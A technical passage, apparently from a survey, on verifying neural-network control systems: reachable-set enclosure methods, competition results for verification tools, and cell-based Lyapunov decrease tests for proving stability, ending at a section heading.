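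Chen and colleagues compared recursive and one-shot analysis on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to reproduce the closed loop at intervals of 0.05 seconds and bounded it with linear programs over triangles. Over eight steps, recursive analysis took 3.1 seconds of solver time and one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds. The recursive boxes became too large to be useful within those eight steps, but the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. In another test, with a separate network as controller, a tanh network in the plant model and a bounded disturbance, they used backward substitution. Over three steps, one-shot analysis took 2.22 seconds and recursive analysis took 1.01 seconds, and the one-shot boxes were tighter. They stopped at three steps because both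 methods became too loose after that. Unrolling removes the error from re-enclosing the state, but the relaxation errors inside the network still accumulate with depth.

One recommendation is to unroll as many steps as time and memory allow. A compromise is to unroll a few steps, enclose the result in a box and continue from there. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this scheme and notes that it is often more tractable than a single large problem, though the boxes can still become too conservative. In the rotation example, unrolling two steps at a time eliminates the wrapping effect because the true set is an upright square after every second step.

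The state can leave [−1, 1]² between the steps for which boxes are computed. The boxes after zero, two and four steps have radii 1, 0.81 and 0.656, but the state that starts at (1, 1) is at (0, 1.273) after one step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) therefore computes the sets for every step from 1 to m − 1 in addition to the jump of m steps. Software can also use sets for several steps to check that a Lyapunov function decreases, as the next section explains.

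The set itself can also store the relation between the first and the current state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* builds a hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x₁, xₜ) for which a trajectory leads from x₁ to xₜ. The method does not unroll the network, but every ReLU layer adds generators and constraints to the set at every time step, so the method needs the cap on binary variables described earlier.

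### Splitting the starting set

Smaller starting sets give smaller errors. The software can cut X₀ into boxes, run the analysis on each, and take the union of the results, which is sound as long as the boxes cover X₀. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. In 2021, Everett, Habibi and How used such partitions together with linear bounds on the network for systems with a network controller. Partitioning has been a standard option in these tools since then.

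The rotation example shows what partitioning can and can't do. Cut [−1, 1]² into N × N equal squares. Recursive analysis tracks the centre of each square exactly and still multiplies its radius by 1.273 per step. After ten steps, the union of the enclosures reaches out to about

0.349 + 10.8/N,

where 0.349 is the true value. With 100 squares (N = 10) the enclosure reaches 1.43 instead of 11.2. To come within 10% of the true value, N must be about 310, which means 96,000 squares. Each additional step doubles the number of squares needed for the same relative accuracy. In this example partitioning only postpones the growth, whereas unrolling two steps removes it. Partitioning helps more with relaxation error, because many neurons become stable on a small box and need no relaxation at all. How many boxes a problem needs is a different question when the software checks a decrease condition over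 a whole region, since the cells must then cover that region and not just a starting set.

### Joining a plant to a network controller

If the plant has its own equations, the software must bound both the controller's output u and the plant's response to it at each step. The simplest way is to bound u on the current set and then let the plant's state and u vary independently, but this can make the enclosure much too large. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u and the controller is the network u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which is just −0.5x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The range of u is also [−0.5, 0.5], and adding this to the interval for x gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The enclosure grows by half at every step, although the true set halves, because the calculation allows x = 1 to occur with u = 0.5 when the controller's output there is −0.5.

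Linear bounds on the controller preserve the connection. For x in [−1, 1] the usual slopes give

−0.75x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.75x + 0.25.

Adding x to all three parts bounds the next state between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. The enclosure is therefore [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact. *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) applies interval methods to nonlinear plants with the same aim. It bounds the plant's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, so that the resulting bounds still account for the interaction between plant and controller.

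For nonlinear plants in continuous time, many tools use Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. Suppose the controller reads the state at fixed times and holds its output constant in between. At each reading, the software computes linear bounds on the controller's output over a box around the current Taylor model. In the example above, it can write u as −0.75x plus an error in [−0.25, 0.25]. Substituting the Taylor model for x turns u into a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval. A differential equation solver then computes a Taylor model of the motion until the next reading. The polynomial preserves the dependence on the starting state across many steps, much as unrolling does, but the error interval is a box, so wrapping can still enlarge it.

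Akinwande and colleagues work in discrete time and use mixed-integer programs. Their systems follow x⁺ = x + δ(F(x) + u(x) + ε), where δ is the length of a time step, F the plant's rate of change, u a ReLU controller and ε a bounded disturbance. To enclose a component of F, the software picks a set of points and stores a lower and an upper value at each. It then connects the points into simplices, which are intervals in one dimension and triangles in two. The polyhedron over each simplex is the convex hull of the lower and upper values at its corners, and the union of these polyhedra must contain the component's graph.

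For example, take sin x on [0, π] with points at 0, π/2 and π. The sine curve lies above the chords by at most 0.21, so the lower values can be 0, 1 and 0 and the upper values 0.211 higher. With five equally spaced points, the gap falls to about 0.07. Some binary variables select the simplex that contains the current state, and others select whether each ReLU is on or off, as in the exact encoding described earlier. This gives a single mixed-integer program for the plant and controller. Minimising and maximising each coordinate of the next state gives a box around the image. The only loss of accuracy comes from the enclosure of F and from using a box. Copies of the program can be chained to cover several steps. Chen and colleagues credit OVERT, an earlier tool that also replaces the plant by piecewise linear relations, with showing that chaining them reduces compounding errors.

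Because such precise methods scale poorly, Akinwande and colleagues' strategy, FaBRIC, combines forward sets from X₀ with backward sets from the goal or the unsafe states. With a disturbance, the states that may reach a target differ from those that must reach it. To prove safety, FaBRIC over-approximates the states that may reach the unsafe set and checks that none of them is in X₀. To prove that the system reaches the goal, it under-approximates the states that must reach the goal and checks that they include all of X₀.

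### How far the tools get

The most direct comparison of complete tools is an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round for systems with network controllers, which tested four tools on twelve benchmarks using the same 64-core server. In most benchmarks the plant evolves in continuous time and the controller reads the plant's state at fixed intervals. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Each team tuned its own settings, and the organisers stress that they do not mean to rank the tools.

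CORA propagates polynomial zonotopes through both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines backward linear bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, can't model a controller that holds its output between readings, so it solved versions of the problems in which the controller acts continuously. This change can reverse the result, as it did for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found a trajectory that violates it under continuous feedback.

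The table lists some of the harder problems. "Subsets" is the number of pieces into which a tool split the starting set, where the report gives it.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with ReLU controller, 20 s | proved, 9 s | proved, 2.9 s (12 subsets) | proved, 66 s (240 subsets) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s (225 subsets) | proved, 825 s (72 subsets) |
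| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s (1,024 subsets) | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95 s | no result | undecided |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s (640 subsets) | undecided |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s (25 subsets) | proved, 7.6 s |

No tool was best on every problem. CORA was more than 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, but could not resolve the double pendulum problem. The number of subsets does not reliably predict the running time. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used a third as many subsets as CROWN-Reach but took twelve times as long. On the oscillator, JuliaReach analysed its subsets one after another, while CROWN-Reach analysed them in parallel.

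An undecided result is not evidence against the controller. On the quadrotor, simulations suggested to the JuliaReach team that the controller works, and JuliaReach proved that it does for a starting set with intervals 100 times narrower. On the docking problem, CORA's enclosure grew extremely large over the 40 seconds, although the simulated trajectories looked stable.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear specification, which requires that the spacecraft's speed never exceed 0.2 + 2nd, where d is its distance from the target and n = 0.001027. The starting set may contribute just as much to the difficulty. At its corner nearest to the target, d is 99 and the speed limit is 0.403, while the highest starting speed is 0.396. The system can therefore start within 0.007 of a violation, and an enclosure with a larger error at that corner can't prove the specification.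 JuliaReach proved it after the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

Frequent control steps also make verification harder. A cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 decisions in the ten-second test. CORA verified this benchmark in 227 seconds, but only after each interval of the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that repeated passes through the network and the plant make the enclosures too loose. They also report that the tools returning from 2025 solved essentially the same problems as the year before. The main change was speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries, for example, cut its time on the ReLU oscillator from 232 to 66 seconds.

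Results on the navigation problem suggest a different remedy, changing how the controller is trained. In this problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and the competition supplies two controllers with the same architecture. The developers trained one in the ordinary way. They made the other more robust by updating its weights using whole sets of perturbed states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller, and had to split the starting set repeatedly, but took only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 subsets for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. The difference between the two controllers is larger than most differences between tools.

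### Networks built to be easy to enclose

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, go further and change the architecture. Their network computes Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋, where both parts are networks with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Raising any input can therefore never lower the output of either part. Over a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, each part takes its smallest value at a and its largest at b, so

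Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a).

Evaluating both parts at two corners gives the enclosure, whatever the network's depth or number of inputs. Ordinary interval propagation gives the same bounds on such a network but took ten to eleven times as long in the reported tests.

The enclosure can still be loose, because the two parts may reach their extremes at different states. In the running example, f(x) = 0.8·min(x, 0) − 0.4·max(x, 0), and the rule encloses the image of [−1, 2] in [−1.6, 0], twice the true width. No other choice of Φ₊ and Φ₋ gives a narrower interval. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that for one input the interval's width is at least the total variation of the function, the sum of all its rises and falls. Here f rises by 0.8 and then falls by 0.8, so the minimum width is 1.6. They extend the result to several inputs by taking the largest total variation along any path on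 which no input decreases.

Since the width is a simple function of the weights, training can minimise it directly. On a wavy test function of one variable, adding a small penalty on it reduced the enclosure's width from 1.82 to 1.004 times the sampled range, with no loss of accuracy. Across all the test problems, the restricted architecture lowered R², a measure of fit whose best value is 1, by at most 0.011.

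In the last experiment, Fingerhut and colleagues trained a mixed-monotone network to predict the levels of two connected water tanks four seconds ahead at a constant inflow, then applied it repeatedly. For each of two depths, they trained three networks and started each from 20 boxes, giving 60 runs per depth of up to 40 steps. At each step, they enclosed the reachable states in a box and used that box as the input to the next step. For comparison, they trained an unconstrained network on the same data and propagated zonotopes through it. They reduced the zonotope's order after each step but did not enclose it in a box before the next.

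With three layers, the zonotope enclosure grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the size of the sampled reachable set within 33 steps. With eight layers, it diverged. Its median size passed one million after 11 steps and reached 2.9·10³⁷ after 30, while the sampled set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude. Of the 60 runs, 19 stayed below a size of 10 and the other 41 exceeded 1,000. Allowing ten times as many generators made the enclosures about ten times smaller after 20 steps but did not delay the divergence, so order reduction was not the cause. The neurons' relaxation errors widened the sets, which in turn made the relaxation errors larger. The boxes of the mixed-monotone network stayed close to the sampled set throughout.

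This comparison involves two different networks as well as two methods, and the tank system suits boxes. A higher level in either tank never leads to a lower level in the other, so the true map from one state to the next is monotone. For a monotone map f, the smallest box around the image of a box with corners a and b has corners f(a) and f(b). Recursive boxes therefore follow the two corner trajectories without wrapping. The rotation example isn't monotone, because its first coordinate falls as the second rises. Even if a mixed-monotone network reproduced it perfectly and used the best possible split into Φ₊ and Φ₋, the radius would grow by a factor of 1.273 at every step and reach 11.2 after ten. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested several time steps only on a system that suits boxes. They also point out that their enclosure bounds only the network's predictions; bounding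 the levels in the physical tanks would require a bound on the model's error as well.

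## Three tests for decrease on a cell

The decrease condition compares each state with its immediate successor, so checking it requires bounds on only one step of the dynamics. Software divides the region of interest into cells, usually boxes, and tries to prove V(f(x)) < V(x) for every state in each cell. It can use its bounds on f in several ways, and the choice largely determines how small the cells must be.

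### The set-to-set test

The set-to-set test uses the output of a reachability tool as it stands. The software encloses the image f(X) of a cell X in a set Y, finds the largest value of V on Y and the smallest value of V on X, and passes the cell if

max V over Y < min V over X.

The test is sound because passing it implies that V(f(x)) < V(x) for every state x in X. The successor f(x) lies in Y, so V(f(x)) is at most the largest value of V on Y. That value is below the smallest value of V on X, which is at most V(x).

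The proof requires only that Y contain the image, so Y can be a box, a zonotope, a star set or the output of a tool that combines a nonlinear plant with a network controller. Y doesn't depend on V, so if a candidate fails, the software can test another on the same enclosures. The two extremes of V are often easy to find. A convex V reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, and minimising it over a box is a convex optimisation problem. If V is a ReLU network, the test remains sound when the software uses an upper bound on the maximum and a lower bound on the minimum.

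The test is strict because it compares the largest V on the image with the smallest V on the cell, and these values usually come from different starting states. In the running example with V(x) = |x|, the image of the cell [−1, −0.5] is [−0.8, −0.4]. The largest V on the image is 0.8 and the smallest V on the cell is 0.5, so the cell fails the test even though V falls by 20% from every state in it. The 0.8 comes from the successor of −1, but the 0.5 is the value at −0.5, whose successor has a value of 0.4.

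For any choice of V, a cell that passes must be disjoint from its image, because every value of V on the image is lower than every value on the cell. So if the system moves only a short distance in each step, cells must be smaller than that distance in at least one direction.

### How small the cells must be

Suppose V falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step, so that V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x) for some ρ between 0 and 1. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of V, m the smallest value of V on the cell, and δ the cell's diameter, the largest distance between two of its states. Every state in the cell then has V(x) ≤ m + Lδ, and every successor has V(f(x)) ≤ ρ(m + Lδ). With an exact image, the cell passes if ρ(m + Lδ) < m, which means

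δ < (1 − ρ)m/(ρL).

The permitted diameter is proportional to 1 − ρ, the share of V lost in one step, and to m, which is small near the equilibrium.

If V grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the origin, the shell of states in d dimensions where V lies between c and 2c has a volume proportional to cᵈ. A box of the permitted diameter has a volume proportional to ((1 − ρ)c)ᵈ. The factor cᵈ cancels, so each shell needs on the order of (1 − ρ)⁻ᵈ boxes, however close it is to the origin. With six state variables, and leaving out constant factors, this is about a million boxes per shell for ρ = 0.9 and about 10¹² for ρ = 0.99.

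In the running example, suppose the cells must cover the states with 0.01 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. On a cell [−b, −a] both neurons are stable, so even interval arithmetic returns the exact image [−0.8b, −0.8a]. The cell passes if 0.8b < a, so its outer end must be less than 1.25 times as far from the origin as its inner end. The outer end of the whole range is 100 times as far out as the inner end, and ln 100/ln 1.25 is 20.6, so the negative side needs 21 cells. On the positive side V falls to 0.4 times its value, so the limit on the ratio is 2.5 and six cells are enough. If f(x) were 0.99x on the negative side, that side would need 459 cells.

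Values of ρ close to one are common when a model has a short time step. If V decays at a rate of 1 per second in continuous time, sampling the system every 0.1 seconds gives ρ ≈ 0.905, and sampling it every 0.01 seconds gives ρ ≈ 0.990. The motion is the same, but the set-to-set test needs about ten times as many cells along each dimension with the shorter step.

Cells must be smaller still if the image is inexact. Suppose the enclosure raises the largest value of V on the image by at most κδ, where κ is a constant. This is reasonable for small cells because halving a neuron's bounds l and u also halves the height of its triangle. The condition becomes ρ(m + Lδ) + κδ < m, and the permitted diameter is (1 − ρ)m/(ρL + κ). A loose method therefore changes the constant in front of (1 − ρ)⁻ᵈ in the number of cells, but not the power. If κ equals ρL, the diameter halves and the number of cells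 grows by a factor of 2ᵈ.

Far fewer cells can be enough if they follow the level sets of V. If V ranges over [a, b] on a cell, an exact image passes whenever ρb < a, whatever the cell's size along the level set. For example, take x⁺ = 0.9x in the plane with V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|), whose level sets are squares, and cover the states where V lies between 0.5 and 1. Seven square rings of four long rectangles each are enough, for a total of 28 cells. The coarsest uniform grid that lines up with the region and passes has squares of side 0.05 and needs 1,200 of them. But rectangles fit the rings only because the level sets of V have flat faces parallel to the axes, and long cells cross more of the surfaces on which the neurons of f switch, so their images are harder to enclose tightly.

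If a bounded disturbance acts on the system, the set-to-set test changes only in that Y must contain the successors under every disturbance. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, define value functions, which play a role similar to V, on compact sets of states instead of single states. They evaluate these functions using approximations of reachable sets. They also prove that, if f is continuous and the attracting set satisfies a local stability condition, the states from which every disturbed trajectory converges to the attracting set are the same as those from which the reachable set converges to it as a whole. Continuous-time results of this kind usually require additional assumptions.

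### The joint test

The joint test bounds the change in V as a single function of the starting state,

D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x),

and passes the cell if an upper bound on D over X is negative. It is sound because a negative upper bound means that D(x) < 0 at every state in the cell. If f and V are ReLU networks, so is D, which needs a branch that computes V(x) alongside V(f(x)).

In the running example, V(f(x)) = w₁ + w₂ with w₁ = ReLU(f(x)) and w₂ = ReLU(−f(x)), while V(x) = y₁ + y₂. Consider the whole negative side, [−1, −0.01], as one cell. The network's output f(x) lies in [−0.8, −0.008], so w₁ is off and w₂ = −f(x) = 0.4y₁ + 0.8y₂. Backward substitution therefore turns w₁ + w₂ − y₁ − y₂ into

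−0.6y₁ − 0.2y₂.

On this cell y₁ is off and y₂ = −x, so D(x) = 0.2x, and its largest value is −0.002. On [0.01, 1], D(x) = −0.6x, and its largest value is −0.006. Two cells are therefore enough, one for each sign of x. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.8, one cell is still enough on the negative side, because D(x) = 0.01x is negative throughout it.

Putting f and V into one network doesn't by itself preserve the link between V(f(x)) and V(x). Interval arithmetic on the joint network subtracts the smallest value of V(x) from the largest value of V(f(x)), which is exactly the set-to-set test. Backward linear bounds do better because they keep coefficients instead of numbers. V(f(x)) contributes 0.8 to the coefficient of y₂ and V(x) contributes −1, which combine to −0.2 before the software looks for the worst state in the cell. Zonotopes also preserve the link, because V(f(x)) and V(x) depend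 on the same coefficients β of the starting state.

The software must carry x past the layers of f without relaxing it. The identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a poor way to do this because both neurons are unstable on any cell that crosses x = 0, and relaxing them introduces error. An always-on neuron, like the ReLU(x + 1) used earlier on [−1, 2], avoids this error.

The link is weakened wherever a neuron is unstable. In one dimension, the neurons of V(x) = |x| switch only at the origin, but in the plane their switching lines run through the whole region. Take x⁺ = 0.9x with V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, and the cell [0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5]. The true change is −0.1(|x₁| + |x₂|), which is at most −0.05. Both copies of |x₁| are affine on this cell, so they combine to −0.1x₁. But the software needs an upper line for |0.9x₂| and a lower line for |x₂|. The upper line is the constant 0.45, and the best lower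 line is 0, which gives

D(x) ≤ −0.1x₁ + 0.45 ≤ 0.40.

The cell fails the test because the upper line overestimates the successor's |x₂| by 0.45 at x₂ = 0, and the bound for the current state does not offset this error. Tuning the slopes cannot help, because the linear program over the triangles gives the same result.

If x₂ ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the error in this example is 0.9·(−2lu)/(u − l). The error is zero when either end is zero, so cutting the cell along x₂ = 0 gives two cells on which the bound equals the exact value, −0.05. A cell centered on that line passes the joint test only if its half-width in x₂ is below 0.056, but it can be long in the x₁ direction. The set-to-set formula gives the same number as the limit on the cell's diameter. For this system, the joint test therefore needs narrow cells only across the lines where a neuron switches, while the set-to-set test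 needs small cells everywhere.

The sampling check that Richards and colleagues describe is also a joint test, since it uses a Lipschitz constant of D to bound D between samples. But this constant only limits how steep D can be and does not give the direction of the slope. With the constant 0.6, which is valid on the whole line, a sample at the centre of [−b, −a] proves decrease on the cell if b < 2a. Covering the negative side then takes seven cells, fewer than with the set-to-set test but more than with linear bounds.

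Mixed-integer programs can make the joint test exact. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) encode the layers of the controller, of V at the current state and of V at the next state in one program, using the same variable x. The solver then searches for a state at which V fails to fall by at least a small amount ζ. If it proves that no such state exists, the decrease condition holds on the region. Only the plant's equation needs an approximation, and Wu and colleagues enclose it between piecewise linear bounds. This enclosure can cause false alarms, so one has to check any state the solver finds with the true equation. They also use the program to train controllers, adding each violating state to the training data. On two of their four benchmarks, a cart-pole and a planar model of a vertical take-off aircraft, they report that theirs is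 the first automated method to return a provably stable controller.

### Letting V rise for a few steps

Some systems converge even though a simple V does not fall at every step. One example is the rotation x⁺ = 0.9·R(45°)x, whose recursive boxes grew while the true set shrank. Let V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|). The state (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.273), so V rises from 1 to 1.273, and no sound one-step test can pass a cell that contains (1, 1). Two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees and scale it by 0.81. The 90-degree rotation only swaps the coordinates and changes one sign, so V(f²(x)) = 0.81·V(x) at every state.

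The several-step test checks

V(fᵏ(x)) < V(x),

where fᵏ applies f k times. The software can enclose the reachable set after k steps and compare it with the cell, or unroll the network and bound V(fᵏ(x)) − V(x) jointly.

This condition proves stability if it holds on a whole sublevel set. Let S be the set of states in a region D with V(x) ≤ c, and suppose that S is closed and bounded with the origin in its interior. Suppose also that fᵏ maps S into D and that V(fᵏ(x)) < V(x) at every state of S except the origin. Since fᵏ is continuous and fixes the origin, the Lyapunov theorem applies to it. From any start in S, the states at times 0, k, 2k and so on therefore stay in S and converge to the origin. The state at an intermediate time jk + i is fⁱ applied to the state at time jk. Since fⁱ is also continuous and fixes the origin, the intermediate states converge too, and stability follows in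 the same way.

The state may leave S between these times. In the rotation example with S = [−1, 1]², a trajectory from (1, 1) leaves S after one step and returns after two. This matters if the model is valid only on a limited domain. If that domain is [−1, 1]², the intermediate states must also stay in it, and the largest square S that guarantees this has a radius of 1/1.273 ≈ 0.786.

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, connect such conditions to the ordinary theorem. Define

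W(x) = V(x) + V(f(x)) + … + V(fᵏ⁻¹(x)).

Moving one step forward drops the term V(x) and adds V(fᵏ(x)), so W(f(x)) − W(x) = V(fᵏ(x)) − V(x). W is therefore an ordinary Lyapunov function exactly when V passes the several-step test (if V is continuous and positive away from the origin). For the rotation with k = 2,

W(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|) + 0.636(|x₁| + |x₂|).

Its sublevel sets are octagons, and it falls from 2.273 to 2.083 when the state moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1.273). The several-step test thus lets us use a simple V instead of a more complicated function that contains copies of f. If f is a ReLU network and V is quadratic, W can have a different quadratic formula on each activation region. Bof and colleagues use the same sum with V(x) = ‖x‖² for exponentially stable systems, so for these systems the squared distance passes the test for every sufficiently large k. The difficulty is then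 in enclosing k steps accurately rather than in finding V.

### Averages over several steps

Ahmadi and Parrilo also allow a mixture of steps. With two steps, their condition is

τ(V(f²(x)) − V(x)) + (V(f(x)) − V(x)) < 0

for a fixed τ ≥ 0. Setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary decrease condition, and a large τ approaches the plain two-step test. With τ = 1, V(x) must exceed the average of V at the next two states.

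Their one-dimensional example multiplies x by 0.4 if |x| ≥ 9, by 0.75 if 7 ≤ |x| < 9, by 1.5 if 6 ≤ |x| < 7 and by 0.5 if |x| < 6. The trajectory from 8 goes to 6, 9, 3.6 and 1.8. No quadratic V passes the one-step test, because the state moves outwards from 6 to 9, or the two-step test, because it moves from 8 to 9 in two steps. But V(x) = |x| passes the mixed condition for any τ between 1.25 and 2. With τ = 1.5, the left side is −0.5 at x = 8 and −0.6 at x = 6. This V also passes the plain test with k = 3, since |x| falls to at most 0.45 times its value over any three steps. This f jumps at 6, 7 and 9, so it isn't a ReLU network and W isn't continuous, but convergence still follows from the fixed factor.

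The more general version uses V¹ to measure the change over one step and a different function, V², to measure the change over two. The condition is then linear in the two unknown functions, so for polynomial systems convex optimisation can search for both at once.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, apply a related condition to learned controllers. They require

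(1/M)·(σ₁(x)V(f(x)) + … + σ_M(x)V(f^M(x))) < V(x),

where the weights σᵢ(x) are non-negative, may depend on the state and have an average of at least one. At least one of the next M states must then have a lower V than the current one, since otherwise the weighted average would be at least V(x). Long and colleagues follow the trajectory from one such return to the next. The values of V at the returns fall to zero, and since the gaps are at most M steps, the states in between converge too. The stability part of their proof assumes that a state with a lower V is also closer to the origin, which is false for most V. Following sublevel sets of V instead of distances repairs the argument.

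By the same reasoning, k can differ from cell to cell. The software can accept a cell once V is lower after k steps for some k up to a fixed M.

Long and colleagues build an ordinary Lyapunov function from V when every weight stays above a positive constant. They call finding an explicit formula that allows zero weights an open problem. Ahmadi and Parrilo's more general sum gives such a formula if the weights don't depend on the state and the last weight is positive. The problem remains open for state-dependent weights.

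Long and colleagues tested the condition on three systems. For each M, they trained a controller and a function V together, then ran α,β-CROWN to check that every state in the domain either has V at or above the chosen level or satisfies the condition and has all M successors in the domain. The weights were fixed numbers, such as 0.4 and 1.6 for M = 2. The table gives the volume of the certified region, estimated from a million random states in each of ten trials.

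| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, 2 states | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking, 2 states | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The certified region of the pendulum more than doubled, but those of the other two systems grew by only about 10%. Each entry comes from a separately trained controller, so the gains reflect both the condition and the training. Longer horizons also took longer to verify.

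The paper's evidence for existing reinforcement-learning controllers is weaker because it comes only from sampled states. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gain height, so a condition that lets V rise temporarily suits it. The condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum, with M = 15, and at all 1,000,000 sampled for a cart-pole, with M = 20. Long and colleagues report that verifying such controllers together with learned weights is still too hard for existing tools.

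The motivating example for the method is the system x⁺ = 2x + u, whose controller minimises the sum of x² + u² over time, with later costs discounted by γ per step. The loop is stable if and only if γ > 1/3. An earlier set of matrix inequalities can prove stability only for γ > 0.809, while a two-step version reaches 0.623 and longer horizons come closer to 1/3. But the closed loop is x⁺ = Fx for a single number F, so x² falls in one step whenever the loop is stable. The gap arises because the inequalities must hold for every input u, not only the one the controller applies, so it doesn't show that this system needs a several-step test.

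### Fewer cells through longer steps

Using several steps also helps when V does fall at every step, because the set-to-set test then compares values that lie further apart. If V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x) at each step, then V(fᵏ(x)) ≤ ρᵏV(x), and an exact k-step image passes once the cell's diameter is below (1 − ρᵏ)m/(ρᵏL). For ρ = 0.99, ten steps allow cells about ten times as wide. If each step takes one pass through the network, this saves no computation in one dimension, since there are a tenth as many cells but each needs ten passes. In d dimensions there are about 10ᵈ times fewer cells, so the saving can be large. It depends on tight enclosures over ten steps, and the wrapping effect can eliminate it.

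The table lists the numbers of cells for the running example on 0.01 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. The last column uses a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.8 on the negative side.

| Test | Negative side | Positive side | Negative side, factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-to-set, one step | 21 | 6 | 459 |
| Set-to-set, ten steps | 3 | 2 | 46 |
| One sample per cell, Lipschitz constant 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 139 |
| Joint, linear bounds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

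### Continuous time

For a differential equation ẋ = f(x), the decrease condition is ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. Both ∇V and f are evaluated at the same state x, so the software only has to show that this one function of x is negative on the cell, without computing a set of next states.

Bounding the two factors separately can still lose the link between them. Consider a spiral with velocities ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ − x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, and let V(x) = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The gradient of V is x itself, so the rate of change is

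x₁(−0.1x₁ − x₂) + x₂(x₁ − 0.1x₂) = −0.1(x₁² + x₂²).

The terms with x₁x₂ cancel, and V falls everywhere except at the origin. On the cell [1, 1 + s]², intervals for the gradient and the velocity give an upper bound of −0.2 + 1.9s + s² on the rate of change of V, which is negative only if s < 0.1. To pass larger cells, the software must cancel the x₁x₂ terms before it computes the intervals. The limit on s depends on how slowly V falls compared with how fast the state moves, not on a time step.

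When V is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each activation region. A cell that crosses a switching surface contains states with different gradients, and shrinking the cell does not reduce the jump between them. *Hyperlyve* avoids this problem by using the activation regions of V as its cells. On a region with gradient g, it searches for the maximum of g·f(x).

V has no gradient on the surfaces between regions, but checking each region together with its boundary is enough. A trajectory at a boundary state x moves with velocity f(x), and a short line segment from x in that direction lies in one of the neighbouring regions. V therefore changes at the rate g·f(x), where g is V's gradient in that region, and the check has already shown that this rate is negative.

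For general smooth f, *Hyperlyve* searches for the largest value of g·f(x) with a global optimiser called SHGO, which samples the region and improves the best samples. The search is guaranteed to find the true maximum only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so a finite run can miss a violating state. This step is therefore not strictly sound, although the paper describes the whole method as sound and complete. The paper leaves a formal method for this step to future work. A sound alternative is to bound g·f(x) with linear bounds or interval arithmetic and split the region where the bound is inconclusive.

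The continuous-time test also assumes that a network controller reacts at every instant. This assumption reversed the result for the competition's single pendulum. If the controller holds its output constant between readings, the check needs either a discrete-time test on the map from one reading to the next or bounds on the motion between readings.

In continuous time, the several-step test requires V to be lower after a fixed time d than it is now. The integral of V along the next d units of a trajectory is the counterpart of the sum W, and its rate of change is V(x(t + d)) − V(x(t)). *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) proves that a continuously differentiable V satisfies the paper's finite-time conditions for a given d if and only if this integral is a Lyapunov function. But checking V directly requires the state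 at time t + d, so the software must again enclose a reachable set.

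## From passed cells to a stability result

If every cell passes, V falls in one step from every state that the cells cover. This does not yet prove that the system converges, because a cell containing the equilibrium can never pass, a trajectory may leave the covered region, and the physical plant may behave differently from its network model.

### Why cells at the equilibrium fail

Both tests fail on any cell that contains the origin, however small the cell is. The smallest V on the cell is zero, and the image contains the origin, so the largest V on the image is at least zero and the set-to-set test fails. The joint test fails because V(f(x)) − V(x) is zero at x = 0 and so has no negative upper bound. Approaching the origin with smaller and smaller cells takes infinitely many of them. In the running example, the set-to-set test needs 21 cells to get from −1 to −0.01, another 21 to get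 to −0.0001, and so on.

### Proving convergence to a neighbourhood

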